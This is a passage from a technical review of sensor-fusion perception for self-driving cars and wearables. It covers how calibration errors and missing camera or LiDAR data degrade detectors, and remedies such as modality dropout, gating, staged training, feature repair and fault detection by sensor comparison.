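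Sensors worn on the body have the same weakness. If a motion sensor slips 30 degrees around the wrist, the reading on an axis that used to register the full 9.8 m/s² of gravity may fall to 8.5, while the axis next to it registers 4.9, even though the wearer is still. Some prosthetic hands are controlled by electrodes that pick up muscle activity through the skin. When the socket shifts, each electrode lies over a slightly different mix of muscles, so the same intended grip produces a different signal.

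In the preprint *Pre-Logit Decoder Fusion for Five-Modality Segmentation with Unaligned T/UV Auxiliaries*, Brenner, Reyes and colleagues measured how a shifted image affects a system of this kind. The system's main camera unit records aligned colour, depth and near-infrared images. Separate thermal and ultraviolet cameras have different lenses and views, and the system has no calibration to align them. The researchers trained six versions of the network to label every pixel in scenes of fresh produce and plastic replicas, then shifted or removed the thermal or ultraviolet image. They scored each version by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

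| Input | Loss after a 20-pixel shift | Loss after a 40-pixel shift | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 3.6 | 7.7 | 24.6 |
| Ultraviolet | 1.7 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In this test, shifting an input did far less harm than removing it. The score fell by 2.6 points for a 20-pixel shift and 37.6 for removal, but the paper's comparison exaggerates the difference because the removal figure also covers the colour and depth inputs, which the researchers never shifted. For the thermal and ultraviolet inputs alone, removal lowers the score by 20.7 points on average.

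The shifts look more harmful when Brenner and colleagues compare the shifted system with single-modality baselines. The fused result fell below the baseline in 8.2% of cases with a 20-pixel shift and 29.3% with a 40-pixel shift. Most of these failures involved the thermal image. When it shifted by 40 pixels, five of the six networks beat the baseline in only 25 to 55% of cases.

The sixth network, which uses simple gates to control how much each input adds, stayed above the baseline every time. It lost 7.5 points under the shift, almost the same as the 7.4 lost by a network that beat the baseline in only 25% of cases, so the two were about equally sensitive to the shift. The sixth network most likely stayed ahead because it started with a larger advantage over its baseline.

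### When a displaced sensor is worse than none

Fused systems usually do better with moderately miscalibrated cameras than with LiDAR alone. Kårefjärds and colleagues report a score of 39.7 for PointPillars, a LiDAR-only detector of the type used in their fused system. Liang and colleagues' fusion method still scored 46.4 with camera errors of up to 3 degrees. Simply stacking the maps scored 37.4, so that system would probably have done better without its cameras. The comparison is approximate because the models were trained differently.

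The limit is similar in the MambaFusion results. When all the cameras fail, the complete system retains 87.9% of its NDS. Without the alignment step, the system retained 92.8% with errors of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, and its implied score at 2 degrees is about 87% of normal, so its cameras may no longer have been helping at that point. With the alignment step, it retains about 94% at 2 degrees.

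Errors that affect the LiDAR can be much more serious. Many detectors combine several successive LiDAR scans into a denser point cloud, using the car's record of its own motion to align them. If that record is wrong, the scans no longer match and objects smear across the map. The nuScenes-C suite includes this fault, and Narayanan and colleagues list scores for it.

| Detector | Intact (mAP) | Wrong record of the car's motion (mAP) |
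|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 59.3 | 11.0 |
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 27.6 |
| FUTR3D | 64.2 | 31.9 |
| RoboFusion | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 51.0 |

Miscalibrated cameras barely affected TransFusion, but here it lost 57 points and scored below the LiDAR-only detector. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored 34.7 on the intact data. TransFusion, BEVFusion-MIT and FUTR3D all scored lower than that, so switching to DETR3D would have given better results than any of them. RoboFusion and MambaFusion stayed above 34.7, although a stronger camera-only model would raise the score they need to beat.

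A rotated sensor can also be useful for near objects and harmful for distant ones. In the earlier example of two sensors measuring the distance to a wall, a shift became harmful at 22 centimetres, which a 1-degree rotation causes at a range of about 13 metres. Switching the sensor off would discard good data about near objects, but relying on it at every range would misplace distant ones. MambaFusion sets the weight g separately for each cell of the map, using distance from the car as one input. It could therefore learn to rely less on a misaligned camera at long range if its training included misaligned cameras.

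## Why trained systems lean on one sensor, and how to correct it

BEVFusion-MIT's network layout explains part of its collapse without LiDAR, and training explains much of the rest. A model with two weights shows how training can make one sensor dominate.

### The faster input takes over

Suppose sensors A and B both measure a quantity s without any noise, but A reports 3s and B reports s. The model's estimate is

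ŝ = w_A · 3s + w_B · s

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the input that the weight multiplies. A's input is three times as large, so w_A grows three times as fast. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at w_A = 0.3 and w_B = 0.1. A then supplies 0.9 of the estimate and B supplies 0.1.

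With both sensors working, the estimate is perfect. If A fails and reads zero, the model returns 0.1s, even though B still reports s exactly. If B fails instead, the model returns 0.9s. The model relies more on A because it learned from A faster, not because A is more reliable. Once the error reached zero, training stopped increasing w_B.

In a real detector, the difference in learning speed comes less from scale than from how each sensor captures distance. LiDAR points already have positions, but a camera network must learn to estimate distance before its features help to place a box. By then, the LiDAR features may already have removed most of the error.

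Two 2022 papers studied this effect in deep networks. Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of data and network, that inputs compete during joint training and that the network learns useful features from only some of them. They called this modality competition. Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model gains from each input when it already has the other, and found lopsided gains across several tasks. They proposed balancing how quickly a model learns from each input.

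Kim and Ghosh showed in 2019 that even a linear fusion model may not withstand noise in a single source. The two-weight model helps explain why. Any weights with 3w_A + w_B = 1 fit the intact data perfectly, so a model that relies on one sensor can have the same training error as a model that uses both.

*UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) measured the imbalance in a driving detector, also called UniBEV, that was trained on a mixture of intact samples and samples with one sensor missing. When the incomplete samples always lacked LiDAR, the detector never trained on LiDAR alone, yet it still scored 45.5 mAP using only LiDAR. When the incomplete samples always lacked the cameras, it scored only 3.0 using only cameras. Training with both kinds of incomplete sample raised the scores to 58.2 for LiDAR alone and 35.0 for cameras alone. The LiDAR network had learned most of what it needed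 while training alongside the cameras, but the camera network needed training without LiDAR.

### What happens after the streams meet

The camera features may have been useful despite the 3.0, because the later layers may have been unable to use them without LiDAR. Suppose one of those layers adds up the evidence for a car from the camera and LiDAR maps and reports a car when the total exceeds 1.0. If each map typically contributes 0.7, the total is 1.4 and the layer reports the car. Without LiDAR, the total is 0.7 and the layer misses the car, though the camera evidence hasn't changed. A threshold of 0.5 would have worked in both cases, but training on intact data doesn't push the threshold down because 1.0 already works when both sensors are present.

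Damaged data can do more harm than missing data. A fusion filter usually covers several neighbouring cells of the map, so one false LiDAR point changes the features around it, and each later filter spreads the change further. Zhang and colleagues call this contamination of the shared map. At the fourth of their five levels of simulated snow, BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.0 mAP and the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint scored 11.9, so the fused detector would have done better without its cameras. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes the same failure in systems that label LiDAR points, where camera failures and calibration errors lowered scores by 5 to 16 points.

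Processing one sensor's data can also depend on data from another. For example, a detector may use LiDAR distances to place image features on the map. If those features never reach the right map cells, better training of the later layers can't help.

### Modality dropout

The most common remedy is modality dropout, which removes an input at random during training. Zhang and colleagues use the same proportions as CMT, one of the robust detectors in their comparison:

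1. Take a training sample, consisting of six images, a LiDAR point cloud and the labelled boxes.
2. Leave the sample intact with a probability of 0.50. With a probability of 0.25, replace the point cloud with an empty one. With the remaining probability of 0.25, replace all the images with zeros.
3. Run the network and compare its boxes with the labels, which stay the same in every case.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, and move on to the next sample.

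When LiDAR is missing, the network can reduce its error only by using the images. LiDAR's head start no longer matters in those samples.

Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions while training Grace-BEV, their modified version of BEVFusion-MIT. Half of the samples were always intact.

| Samples without LiDAR | Samples without cameras | Both sensors (mAP) | No LiDAR (mAP) | No cameras (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
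| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Removing LiDAR from a tenth of the training samples raised the score without LiDAR from 5.2 to 22.1. Removing it from more than a quarter brought no further gain. The bottom row shows that training can also make a model depend on the cameras. That version was never trained without them and scored 34.8 when they failed, compared with 56.2 for the original BEVFusion-MIT, which had no dropout training.

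Dropout has a price, which the two-weight model also shows. Let a = 3w_A and b = w_B be the two sensors' shares of the estimate. With the proportions above, training minimises

½(1 − a − b)² + ¼(1 − b)² + ¼(1 − a)²

which is smallest at a = b = 0.6. When either sensor fails, the model now returns 0.6s, much better than 0.1s. But with both sensors working it returns 1.2s, where it used to be exact. No fixed pair of weights can be right in every case. A model that averaged the readings of the working sensors could be, if each reading gave a correct estimate of s by itself.

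Dropout can lower a detector's scores substantially. With dropout and no other change, BEVFusion-MIT's score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with all sensors intact and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras. Its score without LiDAR rose, but only to 12.1.

Some of this penalty is avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues added a gate that rescales the combined features according to the current input, the detector scored 67.5 with its sensors intact and the same dropout. This is consistent with the two-weight model, in which the problem comes from processing incomplete inputs the same way as complete ones. However, the gate helped little when LiDAR was lost, raising the score only to 15.5.

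### Training in stages

Grace-BEV combines this gate with two separate ways of placing image features on the map. A guided path uses LiDAR distances, and an image-only path estimates distance from the images. A small network called a router looks at a summary of the LiDAR features and computes a number α between 0 and 1, which mixes the two results:

F_image = α · F_guided + (1 − α) · F_image-only

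The gate then rescales this mixture together with the LiDAR map. The additions make the detector about 3% larger and take almost no extra time.

Training has three phases. First, the image-only path starts from a trained camera-only detector and trains for one more pass through the data without LiDAR. The router and gate then train for three passes with modality dropout, while the networks that supply their features stay fixed. Finally, the whole system trains for three passes in much smaller steps. This order gives the system a working image-only path before it can learn to rely on LiDAR instead.

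| Training | Both sensors (mAP) | No LiDAR (mAP) | No cameras (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Feature networks not fixed in phase 2 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| Without phase 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Phase 1 from scratch | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Everything trained together | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Without phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

Training the camera path from scratch lowers performance by 4.1 points with both sensors, but by 15.2 points without LiDAR. Testing only with both sensors would therefore reveal little of the damage.

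The table leaves open whether training everything together can work. That version scored 41.6 with both sensors, 25 points below the original BEVFusion-MIT, so it was probably undertrained. Wang and colleagues trained UniBEV as a single system for 36 passes with the same dropout proportions, and it scored 35.0 from cameras alone. But UniBEV started from trained image and LiDAR networks, so it had some of the same head start. The main advantage of training in stages may be that it reaches a similar result with less computation.

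To find out what the router contributes, Zhang and colleagues kept the finished detector unchanged and set α by hand.

| Setting of α | No LiDAR (mAP) | 4 of 32 beams (mAP) | 120-degree LiDAR view (mAP) | Missing object returns (mAP) | No cameras (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (image-only path) | 31.6 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 (equal mixture) | 24.1 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| 1 (guided path) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 61.2 |
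| Chosen by the router | 32.8 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 |

Without LiDAR, the guided path produces nothing useful and the image-only path alone scores 31.6. The router adds only 1.2 points, so nearly all of the recovery comes from the image-only path. The router helps more when some LiDAR data remain, beating the image-only path by 14.3 points with four beams and by 16.6 with missing object returns. Simpler rules that set α from the number, density or spread of the LiDAR points averaged about 45 over the five faults, compared with 48.9 for the router and 39.1 for the image-only path.

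Zhang and colleagues report that the router's average α without LiDAR is about 0.49, which is hard to reconcile with this table. The router receives only LiDAR features, and an empty point cloud should produce the same features in every frame, so α should always be close to 0.49. Yet setting α to 0.5 by hand scored 24.1, well below the router's 32.8. The second path clearly helps, but the router's advantage over the fixed setting remains unexplained.

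### Averaging the maps

When a system stacks two feature maps, it has to fill the missing map with placeholder values, usually zeros. UniBEV avoids this by averaging whichever maps are available. A refinement gives each of the 256 features its own pair of weights:

F = a_C · F_camera + a_L · F_LiDAR, with a_C + a_L = 1

If one map is missing, the other gets a weight of 1. After training, the LiDAR weights added up to 149.9 and the camera weights to 106.1, so the fused map drew more on LiDAR overall, though some features drew mostly on the cameras.

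In the two-weight model, averaging alone would not prevent one sensor from dominating. If trained only on intact data, the model would settle on shares of 1.8 and 0.2, which average to 1, and it would return 0.2s after losing A. It would also need dropout to make each reading usable by itself.

Wang and colleagues trained every version of UniBEV with dropout, and stacking then scored almost as well as averaging. The mean score across three conditions (both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone) was 51.9 for stacking, 52.3 for plain averaging and 52.5 for weighted averaging. A deep network can apparently learn to allow for the zeros, which the two-weight model can't.

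UniBEV as a whole comes close to degrading gracefully. Wang and colleagues compared it with its own camera and LiDAR branches trained separately, which are unusually fair baselines. The full system scored 35.0 from cameras alone, against 36.9 for the camera branch, and 58.2 from LiDAR alone, against 57.8 for the LiDAR branch. They attribute much of its advantage over BEVFusion to building the camera and LiDAR maps with the same kind of attention network, which aligns the maps better.

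This design has two limits. The system has to detect that a map is missing before leaving it out of the average. The weights are also fixed after training, so they don't adjust when fog blurs the images or LiDAR covers only part of the scene.

### A separate decoder for each case

MoME can make that choice separately for each candidate object. Park and colleagues first trained its camera, LiDAR and combined decoders (the parts of the network that turn features into boxes) for 20 passes over intact data. Then they froze the decoders and trained only the router for two passes, removing LiDAR from a third of the samples and the cameras from another third. They knew which sensor they had removed, so they could label the correct decoder for every candidate.

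Park and colleagues tried a simpler design that runs all three decoders and keeps the most confident answer. Its intact score was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for CMT, the detector MoME builds on. The decoders had been trained independently, so their confidence scores weren't on the same scale. A decoder that gives every box a confidence of 0.9 will always beat a more accurate one that gives 0.7. The simpler design's retention was 113% because its intact score was so low.

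The router uses a small window around each candidate's position in the LiDAR map and the images. With these windows, average retention over six faults was 80.5%, compared with 78.4% for CMT. When the router used the whole scene instead, retention was 74.1%. A scene-wide summary can't show that LiDAR is missing on the left and working on the right. Sending each candidate to only one decoder also saves time. MoME took 274 milliseconds per scene, compared with 310 for running all three decoders and 270 for CMT.

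### Weights based on estimated uncertainty

A system can also keep both inputs and give less weight to features that seem unreliable. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) does this for camera features in a system that assigns a class to every LiDAR point and groups the points that belong to the same car or pedestrian. Panoptic quality (PQ) measures the system's performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

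During training, the researchers damage an image, for example by changing its brightness or blanking it out. They then measure how far the features at each location move:

d = ‖F_original − F_damaged‖

A small network learns to predict d from the damaged features alone, because no clean copy is available on the road. The system converts the prediction into an uncertainty U between 0 and 1, reduces the camera features accordingly, and adds a selection of them to the LiDAR features:

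U = 1 − e^(−d), and F_fused = F_LiDAR + attention((1 − U) · F_camera)

At d = 0.1 the camera features keep 90% of their strength, and at d = 3 they keep 5%. Like inverse-variance weighting, this gives less weight to less reliable data, but it sets a separate weight for each location in each frame. It protects only against camera faults, since the LiDAR features always pass at full strength.

Mohan and colleagues retrained three rival systems with the same camera dropout, which tests whether dropout is enough.

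| System | LiDAR-only version (PQ) | Both sensors (PQ) | Cameras removed (PQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

When they lose the cameras, all four designs score below their own LiDAR-only versions, UP-Fuse by only 1.2 points and the others by 4.2 to 5.0. Dropout therefore didn't solve the problem for those three. Without cameras, UP-Fuse scores only 1.3 points higher than IAL, a smaller lead than these gaps suggest, because IAL's LiDAR-only version was stronger.

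Training on damaged images lowered the score on intact inputs from 79.6 to 78.9, but adding the uncertainty weighting raised it to 80.7. Mohan and colleagues suggest that this training had made the system too cautious about using good images.

### Filling in missing features

If a sensor drops out only briefly, its last few frames may show roughly what it would have seen. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, add a module that stores features from the last six frames and predicts the change since the most recent one:

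F̂_now = F_previous + predicted change

It also estimates the variance of its prediction at each location, and reduces the influence of uncertain features when the two sensors' maps exchange information. Training needs no simulated faults, because the true features of the current frame serve as the training target. The original detector stays fixed and uses its normal features whenever they are available, so its score with intact sensors doesn't change.

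Li and colleagues removed each of the two sensors, independently and at random, from 10%, 30% or 50% of frames. At the 50% rate, both sensors were missing from a quarter of frames. A detector that uses only the current frame can't find anything in those frames.

| Detector | 30% missing (mAP) | With ModalPatch | 50% missing (mAP) | With ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
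| UniBEV | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| CMT | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 45.4 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

ModalPatch's gains for CMT may be inflated. At the 50% rate, frames divide equally among four cases: both sensors, LiDAR only, cameras only and neither. Averaging CMT's scores for these cases in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, with 0 for neither, gives 42, but Li and colleagues measured 27.2. The same calculation for UniBEV gives 39, much closer to its measured 35.5. The calculation is approximate, but CMT's 15-point gap suggests that it received missing inputs in an unfamiliar form. Part of ModalPatch's gain may come from correcting for that.

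Long failures are harder to fill because, after a few frames without a sensor, the module has to predict from its own earlier predictions, and the errors accumulate. Random removal rarely creates this situation. Even at the 50% rate, a sensor is missing from all of a given set of six consecutive frames only 1.6% of the time. The results therefore apply to brief interruptions, not to a LiDAR that stops working for the rest of the journey.

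A system can also fill in missing features using the other sensor. Mohan describes a detector that learned during pretraining to reconstruct one sensor's hidden features from those of another. This approach needs no past data, but it can recover only information that both sensors capture.

### Repairing a detector already in use

Retraining a detector means testing it again from the beginning, which is a good reason to leave it fixed and add a small module. Thai and colleagues insert theirs just before fusion. For camera features C, the repaired features are

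C′ = C + γ · R(C)

where R is a small network and γ starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training adjusts only the module, using the detector's own errors. A similar module repairs LiDAR features.

On KITTI-C, adding both modules to the detector Focals Conv raised the score for cars from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. The score with intact sensor data hardly changed, and processing took 3.5 milliseconds longer. MoME benefited much less on nuScenes, where its average score over 21 faults rose from 62.2 to 63.2. Its score with intact data fell by half a point, so a module that initially leaves the detector unchanged can still change its performance on intact data once training begins.

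*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) places its module, PFS, after fusion instead. PFS first corrects overall shifts in the features, such as those caused by darkness, then estimates how reliable each cell is, and finally tries to restore what is missing from the unreliable cells. The training target for a cell's reliability is the fraction of its LiDAR points that remain after simulated damage, so a cell that keeps 3 of its 12 points has a target of 0.25.

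PFS runs after the two sensors' features are combined, so it can correct the combined map without changing either sensor's network. But some faults are harder to undo once the features have mixed.

### Faults outside the training set

Real faults will often differ from those in training. The methods differ widely in how far their benefits carry over.

| Method | Faults used in training | Result on a fault outside training |
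|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV | Loss of either sensor | 1.0 to 7.0 mAP above the original detectors in simulated weather |
| UniBEV | Loss of either sensor | 35.9 mAP with a 120-degree LiDAR view, 35.0 with no LiDAR |
| MoME | Loss of either sensor | 50.6 mAP with a 120-degree LiDAR view, 42.5 with no LiDAR |
| UP-Fuse | Camera loss and altered images | 4.4 PQ lost with calibration errors of 5 degrees, 8.3 for IAL |
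| ModalPatch | None | 2.6 to 17.0 mAP gained when frames are missing at random |
| Repair modules on MoME | Damaged images and LiDAR data | 0.3 mAP lost with no LiDAR |

Training on complete sensor loss can prepare a system for partial loss if the system can treat each part of the scene differently. MoME does this and benefits from a 120-degree LiDAR view. UniBEV, which uses fixed weights, gained less than a point from that view in tests by Park and colleagues, but 5.4 points in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

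In fog and at night, MoME's router still sent 99% of candidates to the decoder that uses both sensors, because it had learned to recognise missing inputs rather than degraded ones. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues tested several detectors on blank images, very dark images and images with simulated rain on the lens.

| Detector | No images (mAP) | Very dark images (mAP) | Rain on the lens (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
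| BEVFusion | 62.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| BEVFusion with PFS | 63.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 53.7 | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| SparseFusion | 55.4 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| UniBEV | 56.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| CMT | 62.0 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| MoME | 63.8 | 44.6 | 50.7 |

Among the unmodified detectors, MoME scores highest with no images and lowest with dark ones. Its score is 19 points lower with dark images than with none. CMT, which was also trained with missing inputs, shows the same pattern less strongly. PFS nearly closes the gap for BEVFusion, but PFS was trained on all three of these camera faults.

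Corrupted LiDAR data can have a similar effect. Thai and colleagues tested MoME with crosstalk, in which pulses from other LiDAR units create false points. It scored 10.8 with crosstalk and 42.4 with no LiDAR at all. Their repair modules raised the crosstalk score only to 16.3, so switching the LiDAR off would still have been much better. Other fusion detectors have published crosstalk scores of about 67 to 69, so MoME's result needs independent replication before it is treated as evidence of a general weakness in separate decoders.

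UP-Fuse's night-time results are also only a partial test of how it handles conditions outside its training faults. Mohan and colleagues trained it on daytime scenes and tested it on 15 night scenes. It scored 64.3, about the same as its LiDAR-only version, while the three rival systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their own LiDAR-only versions. But some of UP-Fuse's training images had been altered to match the colours of Dark Zurich, a collection of night-time driving scenes, so darkness wasn't entirely new to it.

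The calibration result tests carry-over better, because none of the altered images were misaligned. Mohan and colleagues credit the uncertainty weighting with the smaller loss. That explanation is uncertain, since a rotated camera still produces sharp images and the uncertainty network takes only camera features as input. The attention step, which can use features from nearby locations, may explain part of the benefit.

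Zhang and colleagues also tested calibration errors and delays without training on either. Grace-BEV scored higher than the original BEVFusion-MIT throughout, but it also scored 1.4 points higher on intact data.

Training with perturbed calibration addresses misalignment. Xia and colleagues used it to restore a long-range detector's score almost completely. PFS was also trained on miscalibration, but its gains were small when the errors reached 2 degrees and 20 centimetres. Those errors had cut BEVFusion's score from 69.2 to 46.8, and PFS raised it by only 0.7. It raised UniBEV's score by 4.9. Xia and colleagues retrained the detector itself, so it could learn to match the sensors' data despite the rotation, whereas PFS receives the fused map only after the fusion layer has combined features from the wrong places.

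## Detecting the fault in operation and responding to it

Some of the remedies above, such as UniBEV's averaging, work only if the system detects that a sensor has failed. When a fault triggers no error signal, the system has to find it in the data while the car is driving.

### Comparing two sensors

The simplest check compares two sensors that measure the same quantity. The errors of the earlier sensors A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 2. While both sensors are healthy, the difference between their readings averages zero and has a standard deviation σ_D of 2.24.

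Suppose an engineer sets an alarm to sound when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 6.7. With Gaussian noise, healthy sensors set it off in only 0.27% of readings. But the alarm isn't very sensitive, because even a shift of 6.7 in one sensor triggers it only about half the time.

Averaging makes smaller faults detectable. The average of n independent differences has a standard deviation of σ_D/√n, which is 0.45 for 25 readings, so the three-standard-deviation limit falls to 1.3. That is below 2.24, the point at which a displaced sensor starts to do more harm than a missing one. However, averaging delays detection, since a batch of 25 takes 2.5 seconds at ten readings a second.

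The table shows how four versions of the test handle a shift of 2.24, assuming the car drives continuously and tests one batch after another.

| Readings per batch | Time per batch | Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Chance that a batch misses the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 6.7 (3 standard deviations) | 37 seconds | 98% |
| 25 | 2.5 s | 1.3 (3 standard deviations) | 15 minutes | 2% |
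| 25 | 2.5 s | 2.2 (5 standard deviations) | 50 days | 50% |
| 64 | 6.4 s | 1.4 (5 standard deviations) | 129 days | 0.1% |

A driver would soon learn to ignore a warning that gave a false alarm every 15 minutes. Raising the limit to five standard deviations almost eliminates false alarms, but each batch of 25 then misses half of the harmful shifts. Later batches can still detect a lasting shift, but one in eight would remain undetected after three batches, or 7.5 seconds. Larger batches solve this but lengthen the minimum delay.

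These figures assume independent errors. In practice, successive readings come from much the same scene and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If every pair of readings in a batch has a correlation of 0.1, 25 readings give only about as much information as 7 independent ones. The limit of 1.3 would then cause a false alarm in about one batch in ten, instead of one in 370.

The engineer also has to choose what to compare. A rotation shifts distant objects further than near ones, so a test for rotation works better if it compares angles, which lets it pool data from near and distant objects. A delay produces no disagreement while everything is stationary. If the system keeps relearning the normal difference from recent data, it gradually comes to treat a slow drift as normal.

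### What redundancy can identify

Comparing two sensors can show that they conflict, but not which one is wrong. Adding a third can identify the faulty sensor if only one has failed. Suppose A reads 10, B reads 10.5 and C reads 16. A and B differ by 0.5, while C differs from both by more than 5, so C is probably faulty. In general, a majority vote needs at least 2f + 1 sensors to outvote f faulty ones.

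Both kinds of check fail when a single cause affects several sensors. If a camera and a LiDAR sit on the same roof rack and the rack turns by 2 degrees, their data still match and a consistency test finds no fault, but both sensors misplace a car 50 metres ahead by 1.75 metres to one side. If a third sensor is mounted elsewhere on the car, a majority vote rejects its correct reading because the two displaced sensors agree.

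Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) gives a method for combining readings from sensors with bounded errors. Each sensor supplies an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The fused interval therefore runs from the smallest to the largest value that at least n − f intervals contain.

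Suppose the error bounds are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and at most one sensor is faulty. The intervals are 9 to 11, 8.5 to 12.5 and 15 to 17. Only values from 9 to 11 lie in two of them, so that is the fused interval. C's interval doesn't overlap it, so C is the faulty sensor.

A smaller fault is harder to trace to one sensor. If C reads 13, its interval is 12 to 14, which overlaps B's between 12 and 12.5. Either A or C could be faulty, so the fused interval is wider, running from 9 to 12.5.

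The method also limits the width of the fused interval. Each end of the fused interval lies in at least n − f of the original intervals. If fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, some original interval must contain both ends, so the fused interval can't be wider than the widest original one. If fewer than a third are faulty, at least one of the intervals containing both ends comes from a working sensor.

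Unlike a weighted average, Marzullo's method doesn't use extra sensors to reduce noise. It also needs true bounds on sensor error, which Gaussian noise doesn't have. If an engineer uses three standard deviations as the bound, a healthy sensor will exceed it in 0.27% of readings. The designer also has to choose f, the number of faulty sensors to tolerate, in advance, so a shared fault that affects more than f sensors can still produce a confident wrong answer.

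### Learned checks of calibration

A camera and a LiDAR don't measure the same number, so a system can't simply subtract one reading from the other. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, trained a network to judge whether their data fit together. The system uses the stored calibration to project the LiDAR points onto the image. One small network then extracts a grid of features from the image, and another does the same for the projected points. During training, the researchers altered the calibration of half of the samples. If D is the distance between the two sets of features at one location, the training penalty there is

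D² for a correct calibration, and max(0, 4 − D)² for an altered one

Training pulls matching features together and pushes mismatched ones apart until their distance reaches 4. A final network uses both grids to classify the calibration as right or wrong.

The calibration check detected 98.0% of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree and 98.4% of position errors between 4 and 10 centimetres on a KITTI recording of 4,541 frames, with no false alarms. An earlier method detected 99.96% of the same rotations, but its reported precision implies false alarms on about 28% of correctly calibrated frames. The new check took 26.5 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, about a sixth of the earlier method's time. It also detected 88 to 93% of errors in the camera's internal settings, such as focal length, although it was trained only on errors in position and angle.

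The check raised no false alarms in 4,541 frames, but if the frames were independent, a check that wrongly flagged one frame in 1,500 would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every two and a half minutes. The correctly calibrated test frames also had errors of at most 0.1 degrees, so the test doesn't cover errors between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees. During training, errors of up to 0.3 degrees counted as correct, which may suit a city car but is too lenient for the long-range truck sensors that Xia and colleagues studied.

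A check of this kind also can't tell which sensor has moved. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) turned either the LiDAR by 3 degrees one way or the camera by 3 degrees the other way, which gives exactly the same error between the two sensors. Four fusion detectors lost much of their performance when the LiDAR had turned but very little when the camera had. Many correction methods always adjust the LiDAR data to fit the camera, so if the camera is the sensor that moved, they put the LiDAR data out of alignment with the car.

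FlowCalib checks the LiDAR against the car's own motion instead. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight back. If the LiDAR has turned by an angle θ, they also appear to drift sideways at a speed of

v · sin θ

which is 35 centimetres per second for a 1-degree error at 20 metres per second. The method removes the ground and all moving objects from successive point clouds, estimates how each remaining point moved, and passes the pattern to a classifier. Since it needs no camera, it could in principle detect a bent roof rack that had turned both sensors together.

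| LiDAR condition | Share flagged as misaligned |
|---|---|
| Aligned to within 0.4 degrees | 26.2% |
| Turned by 0.5 to 1 degree | 79.7% |
| Turned by 1 to 2 degrees | 79.8% |
| Turned by 2 to 5 degrees | 90.3% |
| Turned left or right only | 95.7% |
| Rolled to one side only | 92.9% |
| Tilted up or down only | 24.7% |

When tilt was the only misalignment, the method flagged the LiDAR no more often than when it was aligned. Tahiraj and colleagues suggest this is because tilt moves the whole scene up or down uniformly, while the other rotations affect points differently depending on where they are.

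A false-alarm rate of 26% is far too high to act on a single sample, but a system could combine several. Suppose it raises an alarm only if at least 15 of 25 samples look misaligned. If the samples were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.04%, and the system would still catch over 99% of faults that a single sample catches 80% of the time. Collecting 25 samples would take 12.5 seconds at the test's rate of two per second. Samples from one street probably aren't independent, though, so the real improvement would be smaller. The test also used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects. A car would have to find those objects with its own detector, which the misalignment may already have made less accurate.

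### When a correction makes things worse

A system that detects a miscalibration can estimate the correct calibration and use it, but this restores the original performance only if the estimate is accurate enough.

*CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) separates estimating the calibration from deciding whether to use the estimate. One network estimates the full calibration from each frame. Its mean errors on nuScenes were 5.9 degrees and 25 centimetres, in tests that moved the sensors by up to 25 degrees about each axis and almost two metres. Such an estimate can be a big improvement after displacements that large, but if a knock has turned a camera by only 2 degrees, the estimate would usually have a larger error than the uncorrected calibration.

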